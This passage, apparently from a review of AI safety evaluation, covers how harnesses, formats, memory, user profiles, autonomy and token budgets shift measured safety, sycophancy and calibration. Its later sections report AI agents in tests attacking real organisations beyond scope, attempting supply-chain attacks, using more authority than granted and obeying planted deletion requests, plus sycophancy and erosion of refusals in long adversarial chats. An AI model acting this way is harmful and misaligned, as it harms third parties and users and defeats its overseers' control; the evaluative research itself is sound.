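The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows each model's share of safe responses to direct calls and how many percentage points that share changes with each harness. Gemini's row covers three benchmarks, so its share of safe responses is not comparable with the other models' shares.

| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
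| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Map-reduce lowered the scores of Opus and DeepSeek by about 15 points each but hardly affected Llama 4 or Gemini. Among the five models with complete data, Llama 4 ranked last when called directly and second with map-reduce.

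The sycophancy benchmark shows the sharpest contrast. Map-reduce changed the five models' average score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that chose Opus over Llama 4 because it was less inclined to flatter users would gain 38 points on this benchmark with direct calls, but only about 2 with map-reduce.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When Opus split up a question, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, compared with about a quarter for Llama 4. Across the five models, the final answer resisted the user's view 25% of the time when such details appeared and 40% when they did not. Gringras found this correlation after the fact by searching for keywords, so it suggests an explanation but does not establish one.

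A higher score is not always an improvement. Map-reduce raised scores on XSTest and OR-Bench largely because models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, wrongly refused 37.1% of them, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer dangerous requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%, which a company worried about such requests would consider a loss.

The same data give some support to treating safety as a property of the model. Neither ReAct nor the critic changed any model's overall score by as much as 4 points, so the direct-call result predicted the overall score with either harness fairly well. It predicted scores on individual benchmarks less well, and only four of the 12 harness-benchmark pairings passed the equivalence test. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA rose by 9.7 points with the critic and fell by 37.8 with map-reduce, a range of 47.5 points.

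An analysis of variance attributes 15.1% of the variation in the results to the benchmark and 0.5% to the harness. Much of the benchmark's share reflects differences in the benchmarks' difficulty and definitions of "safe", as average scores on direct calls ranged from 33.8% for sycophancy to 90.8% for BBQ. The harness's share understates how much the harness matters because it measures only the average effect, in which Opus's loss on sycophancy and Llama 4's gain nearly cancel out. Another 1.5% of the variation, about three times the share of the average effect, comes from harnesses having different effects on different benchmarks.

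Gringras also estimated whether the differences between models on a single overall safety score would persist with other benchmarks and harnesses. On a scale from 0 (none would persist) to 1 (all would), his estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide, partly because only five models had complete data, that an overall score could be useless or very good. This result gives a regulator or company no good reason to base a decision on an overall score, though it doesn't prove that such scores are unreliable.

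### Missing answer options

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options. For instance, when the model split up the cab question, a worker might receive only the question of who was uncomfortable with the phone, without the option "can't be determined". The reducer still received the options, but it had to choose between them using answers the workers had written without them.

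Gringras confirmed the loss by recording the messages inside 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 messages that asked the model to split a task, but in only 8 of the 423 messages to workers. He then gave every worker the options on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. Opus answered 189 of them safely with direct calls, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when the workers had the options. Restoring the options thus recovered 29 of the 32 lost safe answers, or 91%. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and 0% for Llama 4.

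Two smaller experiments also suggest that missing information is an important cause. Asking the models to reason at length, without splitting the question, changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the loss. LangChain, a widely used software framework for building agents, has its own version of map-reduce in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, scores fell by 4 points with LangChain's version and by 28 with Gringras's.

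Part of the 7.3-point loss therefore comes from combining this harness with multiple-choice questions, and may not occur where users' questions have no answer options. A similar loss could still occur if the harness dropped other important information. For example, a worker that checks a drug dose without seeing the patient's allergies could make a dangerous mistake, however careful the model is. Gringras recommends that auditors check what share of the safety instructions reaches the model calls that carry out the task.

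The wording of instructions inside a harness can matter as much as its structure. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions, Gringras used three chains that made the same four calls to the model and differed only in how insistently they told it to look for errors. The mildest changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points for every model. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered the BBQ scores of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Under these instructions, models answered "can't be determined" 31.6% of the time when the passage contained the answer, up from 9.4%. Insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised the TruthfulQA scores of all six, by up to 18.7 points. Gringras presents these as descriptive results without the statistical tests he had planned, but the direction was the same for every model. A report that names only the type of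 harness therefore doesn't give enough information to identify the configuration.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The format of a question affects measured safety even without map-reduce. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, one with answer options and one without:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
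| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the models scored about 5 to 20 points higher when they answered in their own words than when they chose from multiple options. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, they scored 9 points lower in their own words, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a right answer than to recall it. The sycophancy result may be due to multiple-choice questions including the answer that would please the user, but Gringras did not test this explanation.

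These differences reflect both the answer format and the scoring method. A program read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. If the judge was lenient, some of the apparent improvement in safety is measurement error. The questions on facts about AI might have served as a check, but there were only ten, so the true difference on them could be anywhere from −16 to +15 points.

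Gringras also reports that the question format can change which model scores best. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1%, but on open-ended ones, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%. This reversal is uncertain because the experiment used only 70 sycophancy questions. On the main study's 500, which were also multiple-choice, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% with direct calls.

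Map-reduce lowers safety scores, even though removing the answer options raised them in the format experiment. In that experiment, the model saw the whole question and the judge scored what it wrote. Map-reduce gives each worker only a fragment of the question, then has to turn the workers' answers back into one of the listed options. When Gringras sent the complete question to three workers and combined their answers, the loss disappeared. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without the three workers. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with the workers and 843 without.

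Errors in scoring software can also be mistaken for harness effects. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for keywords. Replacing the keyword search with a model as judge reversed two of the five exploratory findings and reduced a third, the rate at which workers appeared to leak information, from 39.3% to 4.4%. In a side experiment, a program looking for a single capital letter counted the word "I" as an answer option. The measured gap between two agent frameworks was 48 points before Gringras corrected the program and 15 points afterward. He found the error by reading the raw replies, and none of his statistical checks had caught it.

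### Search access and the interface

Most ChatGPT users type into a website or app, but evaluators usually send questions through the application programming interface (API), which gives programs access to the model without the system prompts and moderation that OpenAI adds to its own product. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two routes using GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users.

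The study used 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with seven categories of safety question. Each question was submitted three times in each of four conditions (website or API, with web search on or off), which produced 4,812 responses within one week. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Interface | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
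| BBQ | API | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| BBQ | Website | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| SafetyBench | Website | 85.9% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website did slightly worse than the API on both benchmarks, although the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy by 7.9 points and the website's by only 1.5, so the website scored higher when search was on. An evaluator who tested the API with search off would have found the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but under conditions quite different from those of someone using the website with search on.

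Search made the system less accurate, which is surprising because it gives the system more information. One possible reason is that many of these questions already contain everything needed to answer them, so web pages can only distract. If so, search might well help with questions about recent events, and the loss of accuracy should not be generalised to them.

Encarnación and colleagues also tested whether the system gave the same answer each time. On BBQ with search on, the website changed its answer at least once in three attempts on 21.2% of questions. The API was most consistent on SafetyBench with search off, where its answers differed on 6.4% of questions. This variation accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between the website and the API. On BBQ without search, two website runs disagreed on 10.0% of questions, while a website run and an API run disagreed on 13.0%. The interface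 does affect the answers, but comparing a single run of each would greatly exaggerate its effect.

The two interfaces differed much more in the sources they cited. On average, only 4% of the web pages that either interface cited for a question were cited by both, even though the answers often agreed. A benchmark that scores only the chosen option would not detect this difference, which would matter to a lawyer or doctor who relies on the sources.

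The evidence on refusals is much more limited. The system declined to answer BBQ questions six times, on four different questions, and never refused the same question on all three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a protection is useless if people can get past it by asking again. Their concern is reasonable, but these questions were harmless and had "can't be determined" among the options, so the six refusals provide little evidence about how consistently the system refuses dangerous questions.

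The audit covers one model. It treats each interface as a whole, so it can't identify which part of OpenAI's software caused the differences.

### Token budgets and compaction

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a restrictive set-up can make a system look safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular investigated this by letting models use many more tokens on hacking tasks than evaluators normally allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only because the limit per attempt rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

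Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding roughly 5.4 points. With 10 million tokens, the same model would succeed about 17% of the time, and getting from 30% to about 35% would take another 50 million. The pattern must end somewhere, since success can't exceed 100%, but a reader who saw only the 5% result couldn't tell how much a larger budget would add.

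At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An evaluator has to pay for many tasks and repeated attempts, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. A test that stops early to save money can therefore understate what a modestly funded criminal could do.

A larger token budget helps only if the harness can handle a long attempt. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the model. With the same type of harness, however, newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones did. Testing with a small budget therefore understates the ability of newer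 models more than that of older ones, and can make progress look slower than it is.

The institute found the same pattern in longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes 7. The gain from a larger token budget, mentioned earlier, required no special technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got much further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22, which represents about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack.

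A fixed budget can still be useful for comparing models. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a task they can complete, so that the results are comparable. It acknowledges that this limit is relatively low.

A test may not measure the skill it is named for, even with a large budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on the industrial control system, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well the model could attack the equipment itself.

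The benefit of a larger token budget may also depend on the domain. AISI cautions that its findings come only from hacking tasks, and that METR's results suggest the gains may stop at high budgets on some software engineering tasks. An evaluator who found that extra tokens no longer helped a model write software would therefore still need to test whether extra tokens helped it hack.

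## How memory, the user and the degree of autonomy change behaviour

In most of the tests described so far, the model received each question in a new conversation, had no information about the person asking and only had to answer. Everyday use is often different. A product may store notes about its users for months, the same advice may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, and an agent may carry out a task instead of explaining how to do it.

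### Conversation history and stored profiles

The software around a model lets it "remember" a user by adding text to what the model reads before it answers. Conversation history is the full record of what the user and the model wrote. A stored profile is a summary of the user, such as their job, tastes and opinions, which the software creates from past conversations. Retrieved notes are short statements that the software extracts from conversations, stores in a database and looks up later. The full history keeps the most information but grows long, while profiles and notes stay short by leaving things out.

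Most experiments on memory measure sycophancy. Memory might increase it by telling the model what the user thinks, even when the current question doesn't.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared history with profiles using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran GPT 4.1 Mini. On average, each student made 90 queries, which produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. Forum readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong in all ten, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

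Each model gave advice under three conditions: without context, with a student's conversation history, and with a profile distilled from that history. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind of memory.

| Model | No context | Conversation history | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
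| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the history, even though it contained less information. The profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the facts about the user do. Neither kind of memory significantly affected GPT 5.1, so remembering users does not inevitably make a model more sycophantic.

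Some of the effect occurs even without information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama results are less reliable than the others, because the model produced gibberish with some contexts and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the real histories.

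### Notes that leave out the correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that store notes. They used language models to write conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked the model under test a question to which that belief suggests a wrong answer. They used 398 questions on science and medicine, and 200 on moral choices where crowdworkers largely agreed about the right thing to do.

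Sycophancy here has a precise definition. Of the questions that a model answers correctly without any context, it is the share that the model answers with the user's mistaken option once it has the history or the notes. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model receives | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
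| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |

The full conversation contains the same mistaken belief as the notes, but it did much less damage. On the two-option moral questions, Mem0 reduced the model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern, with sycophancy of 1.6% when given the full conversation and 40.2% when given Mem0's notes.

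Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to what the notes leave out. If a user says that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant corrects this, a system that extracts facts from the user's messages may store only "the user believes antibiotics cure flu". The model then receives the belief in later conversations without the correction. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes.

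Several of their experiments support this explanation. When the assistant in the original conversation criticised the user's moral belief instead of supporting it, later sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which seems to keep some of what the assistant said. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user then accepted the criticism, the Mem0 figure dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction came from the user, so Mem0 recorded it in its notes.

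The researchers also changed what Mem0 stored. Making it record the assistant's messages as well as the user's cut sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation cut it to 12.8%, although the summary was about as compressed as ordinary notes. Sycophancy therefore seems to depend more on which information is omitted than on how much. Neither change reduced accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend summaries as a finished replacement, because theirs had no way to reconcile new information with old.

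How a memory is presented also affects sycophancy. In another comparison, the researchers gave models the complete conversation, and sycophancy on the moral questions was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with a prompt that presented the conversation as memories. This fits Jain and colleagues' suggestion that instructions about using the memory have a separate effect.

Memory can also help, because it pulls a model towards the user's view whether that view is right or wrong. When the user's belief was correct, Mem0's notes led models to correct 87% of their wrong answers on the moral questions and 38% on the science questions.

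The 41.2% figure comes from a test in which the researchers gave every simulated user a false belief that bore directly on the later question. Real users will seldom hold such a belief, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. Human raters also found many of the scientific conversations only partially realistic. The comparison between notes and full conversations is more informative than either figure alone, because the planted belief was the same in both.

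*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) supports the comparison with a different design. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote all the stored memories, and other models then answered questions using either those memories or the full dialogue. On questions of objective fact, GPT-4o mini's sycophancy was 37.00% with the dialogue and 47.33% with Mem0's notes. On questions that test whether a model applies a memory only where it belongs, Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rose from 24.67% to 35.03% with a different memory system. That system also improved Qwen3-8B's average accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have recommended using it.

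*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 stored memories and asked questions that called for an objective answer. On the 200 questions that tested sycophancy, the median model failed 97% of the time. On another 200 that tested whether irrelevant memories intruded into the answer, the median failure rate was 53%. In a control experiment with five of the models, the researchers removed the memories, and sycophancy failures fell to about 30%.

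A search procedure chose those questions to cause failures. It generated many pairs of memories and questions and kept those that most reliably produced bad responses from a few test models. The 97% therefore shows that such cases exist and affect nearly every model, but not how common they are. The selection also exaggerates the difference between 97% and 30%, because the procedure looked for questions that models failed when the memories were present.

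### Long and short conversations

Even without stored memories, a long conversation or task can change how a model behaves. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on agents with simulated tools. They took harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts from the AgentHarm benchmark and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to each task. Some of the padding was random tokens and some was ordinary prose, such as fiction or Wikipedia articles.

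With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks at normal length and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80%, but it is unclear how far, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10% while the results section reports that the rate halved. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

Padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate and lowered Grok's, but it also cut GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks from 80% to 40% and Grok's to zero. The changes in refusal rate therefore do not show that one model became safer and the other more dangerous. A model that can no longer follow a long input may refuse a harmful task for reasons unrelated to the harm, or accept it without being able to do it. Hadeliya and colleagues question whether refusal rates are a useful measure of safety when the cause of the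 refusals is unknown. Their results still show that a refusal rate measured on short inputs may not hold for long ones, and that the direction of the change depends on the model.

Unlike padding, a persistent user can respond to each refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pursuing harmful requests. In every model tested, the share of safe responses declined as the conversation went on. The lowest share was 15%, for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

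The decline in safety continued even when the simulated user's messages became more innocent. If a model's safety depended only on the latest message, its responses should have become safer. The earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers remained in the conversation and probably influenced later responses. According to the paper, its data do not establish accumulated context as the only cause. A message such as "please continue" can also look harmless by itself while asking for more of what came before. These results apply to a user who is trying to wear the model down, and they are not evidence that long ordinary conversations become unsafe.

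### The same advice for different users

The same answer can be safe or unsafe depending on the user's circumstances. General advice about paying off debts may be harmless to an adult with savings, but someone with no income and a chronic illness could lose their home by following it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance, using questions that almost anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts. There were six questions on each of eight themes, including debt management and home ownership. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and poor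 health.

The models received only the question. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The advice was the same both times, so any difference between the ratings came from the profile.

Without a profile, the judge typically rated the advice 5 out of 7, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the rating dropped to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models in both health and finance. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about one point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. For low-vulnerability clients, the rating was 5 or 6, so the rating without a profile was about right or slightly too cautious.

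Real users may say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment that added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The models could now adapt their answers to the client. The researchers chose the facts using two rankings. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 kinds of information by how likely they would be to mention them, and 10 professionals ranked the same list by importance for safe advice.

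The added facts helped the most vulnerable clients, whose rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. Who chose the facts made little difference, because users and professionals ranked them so similarly. On health themes, their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts. According to these rankings, users would generally mention the right things first, but five facts are not enough. The users were only predicting what they would disclose, and they might say less in practice.

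These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against those of human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the differences. A judge that reads about debt and illness may lower its rating for almost any answer, including a good one. The stable ratings for low-vulnerability clients show that a profile alone does not lower the rating, but the judge could still be overreacting to signs of vulnerability. Even if the exact differences are unreliable, the basic finding remains that a single rating for an average user can hide a group for whom the same advice is much riskier.

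A model's behaviour can depend on what it infers about the user. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Conversation history by itself did not significantly change these ratings, but they rose by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale when the model could correctly infer the user's politics. Gender and political leaning were not associated with significant changes in sycophancy, although the study's 38 participants were too few to rule out modest ones.

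Memory could help protect vulnerable users, since a system that already knows about someone's illness doesn't need to be told again. But stored profiles also produced the largest increases in sycophancy for three models. It remains unclear whether a profile would help or harm a vulnerable user overall, because Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory features, and Jain and colleagues did not measure the safety of health or financial advice. A fair test would have to measure both the safety of advice and sycophancy in the same system.

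In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, which contains no data, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should assess the interaction between the user and the system, not just the model. They add that an accurate answer can still harm some users, for instance by making a person in a family dispute more certain of a one-sided interpretation. A judge who sees the user's profile could still miss this harm, because it may develop over many conversations.

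### Levels of autonomy

Four levels of autonomy are enough to describe most systems:

1. The system only answers, and a person decides what to do with the answer.
2. The system proposes actions, such as sending an email, and a person approves each one.
3. The system takes some kinds of action by itself and asks a person about the rest.
4. The system pursues a goal over many steps without anyone approving them while it works.

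As autonomy increases, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it leads to others. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that errors can accumulate from one round of an agent's loop to the next, and that some actions are irreversible. At the fourth level of autonomy, a system may base its next ten steps on the result of a mistaken command.

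### The same request as a question and as a task

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that answering questions and taking actions need different kinds of safety. If a model's answer is harmful, the harm is in the text, as with instructions for a crime, and the model can prevent it by refusing to write that text. The harm from an action often depends instead on whether the user gave the model permission. For example, the command that deletes an account from a database is the same whether the account's owner or a stranger requested it.

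Li and Zhao express this in terms of authority. Let *A* be the authority the user has granted, and auth(*a*) the authority that an action *a* uses. The action exceeds the granted authority if auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. One agent uses a tool that can change only that folder, and another uses a tool that can change the whole account. Both complete the task, so a test that counts refusals gives them the same score, although only the first stayed within its authority.

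They therefore want evaluators to report separately whether the agent did what the user intended, whether it stayed within the authority granted, and whether it resisted instructions from anyone else. They cite a study of ordinary requests, with no attacker, in which agents used no more authority than necessary in under 15% of cases. The broader tools were often easier to use because they required fewer details. For example, an agent could use them without giving a folder name.

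Li and Zhao describe a model given extra training to reject malicious instructions. Such a model can reject over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But as an agent with a tool for deleting accounts, it obeyed planted requests to delete them 78% of the time, while the same model without that training refused. The extra training seems to have taught the model to recognise the wording of typical attacks, which these requests did not use.

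In this comparison, the requests differed as well as the setting, so it does not directly compare a question with a task. A direct test would give one model the same requests in both forms and compare how often it refused or caused harm. Li and Zhao report no such test and draw on separate studies at different levels of autonomy. The AgentHarm experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues contain only tasks, so they don't provide one either. There is good reason to expect a difference between answering and acting, but these studies do not show how large it is for any particular model.

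Li and Zhao go further and claim that training cannot make a model's actions safe, because the necessary information is missing from what the model reads. This seems too strong. The original model in their example refused to delete the account, so something in the text must have given it a reason to refuse. An operator can also write the limits of an agent's authority into its instructions. Li and Zhao recommend that software outside the model check each action against a list of permissions. This is sensible even if training helps, because instructions do not always keep an agent within its limits.

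### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models at the highest level of autonomy, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI gave them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

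The actions were unevenly distributed. Since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from one run and all the others from Anthropic's Mythos 5, the rates for each model are:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, and AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, without which the total might have been much lower. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence of restraint, because they had only 44 runs between them.

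According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the simulated networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI lists this omission among the possible causes, along with the difficulty of the task and some misconfigured prompts. Live internet access and disabled classifiers were part of every run, so the runs cannot show how much either setting contributed. AISI does not know whether or when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

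In September 2026, AISI reported a second test, this time entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

The same two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in the OpenAI test described earlier, only Sol went beyond the authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that made Astra look worse, although the accompanying system card described some of them.

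Both results could be correct. The tests used different tasks and counted different behaviour, and a model may respect one kind of boundary more reliably than another. According to The Next Web's description, AISI's rates count completed attacks. A less capable model that attempted as many attacks would complete fewer, so part of Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill. Neither test supports a general claim that one of these models stays within its authority better than the other.

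AISI's tests most resemble deployments inside AI companies and at outside testers with special access, where capable agents work unattended on difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards off. AISI warns about harm in internal research and privileged-access settings. Its July rates apply most directly to agents that also have open internet access. The September rates come from a simulation, so they are a less certain guide to what Astra would do on a real network.

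Neither set of rates applies to a chatbot giving advice or to an office assistant that needs approval before it sends anything. The rates also do not apply to the versions that companies sell to the public, which normally run with the classifiers on. A customer's unattended coding agent falls in between, because it may have the same autonomy and internet access but a different task and more safeguards. Its rate could be far lower, but these tests do not measure it.

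AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, which is mildly reassuring. But the institute discovered the July actions only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff then reviewed every run. An organisation that monitors its agents less closely could miss the same behaviour.

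## Whether stated confidence can be trusted across subjects and tools

A richly trustworthy system, in Jones's sense, would signal the limits of its competence. One way to do this is to state its confidence, but stated confidence can match a system's accuracy in one subject, or with one tool, and be badly wrong in another.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Let *f*(*X*) be the confidence a system attaches to an answer *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* that it uses,

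P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*) = *p*) = *p*

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) formally defines calibration for a particular distribution of questions, so a system can be calibrated for one mixture of questions but not for another.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, *n*ᵢ:

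ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

The table works this out for an imaginary system that answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| All | 100 | 74 (74%) | | ECE = 9 |

The system's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 74%, a difference of 7 points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is higher because the system is underconfident at the 60% level, and ECE adds this error to the overconfidence at other levels instead of subtracting it.

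ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a benchmark for searching the Chinese-language web, uses five, while *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. For their main results, ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average of (*f*(*X*) − *Y*)², so lower is better. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and as Detommaso and colleagues point out, a system can have a better score than another and still be worse calibrated.

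### Calibration within groups

As the earlier example of history and medical questions showed, good calibration overall can hide opposite errors in different subjects. Suppose a system attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It is right 95% of the time in geography and 65% of the time in law, and people ask about the two subjects equally often. Out of 200 answers, 95 + 65 = 160 are right, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. Within each subject, however, the ECE is 15 points. A lawyer who relies on the pooled result will expect one wrong answer in five and get more than one in three. If she checks only the answers with confidence below 75%, she will check none of them. The pooled ECE would also change if the mix of questions changed.

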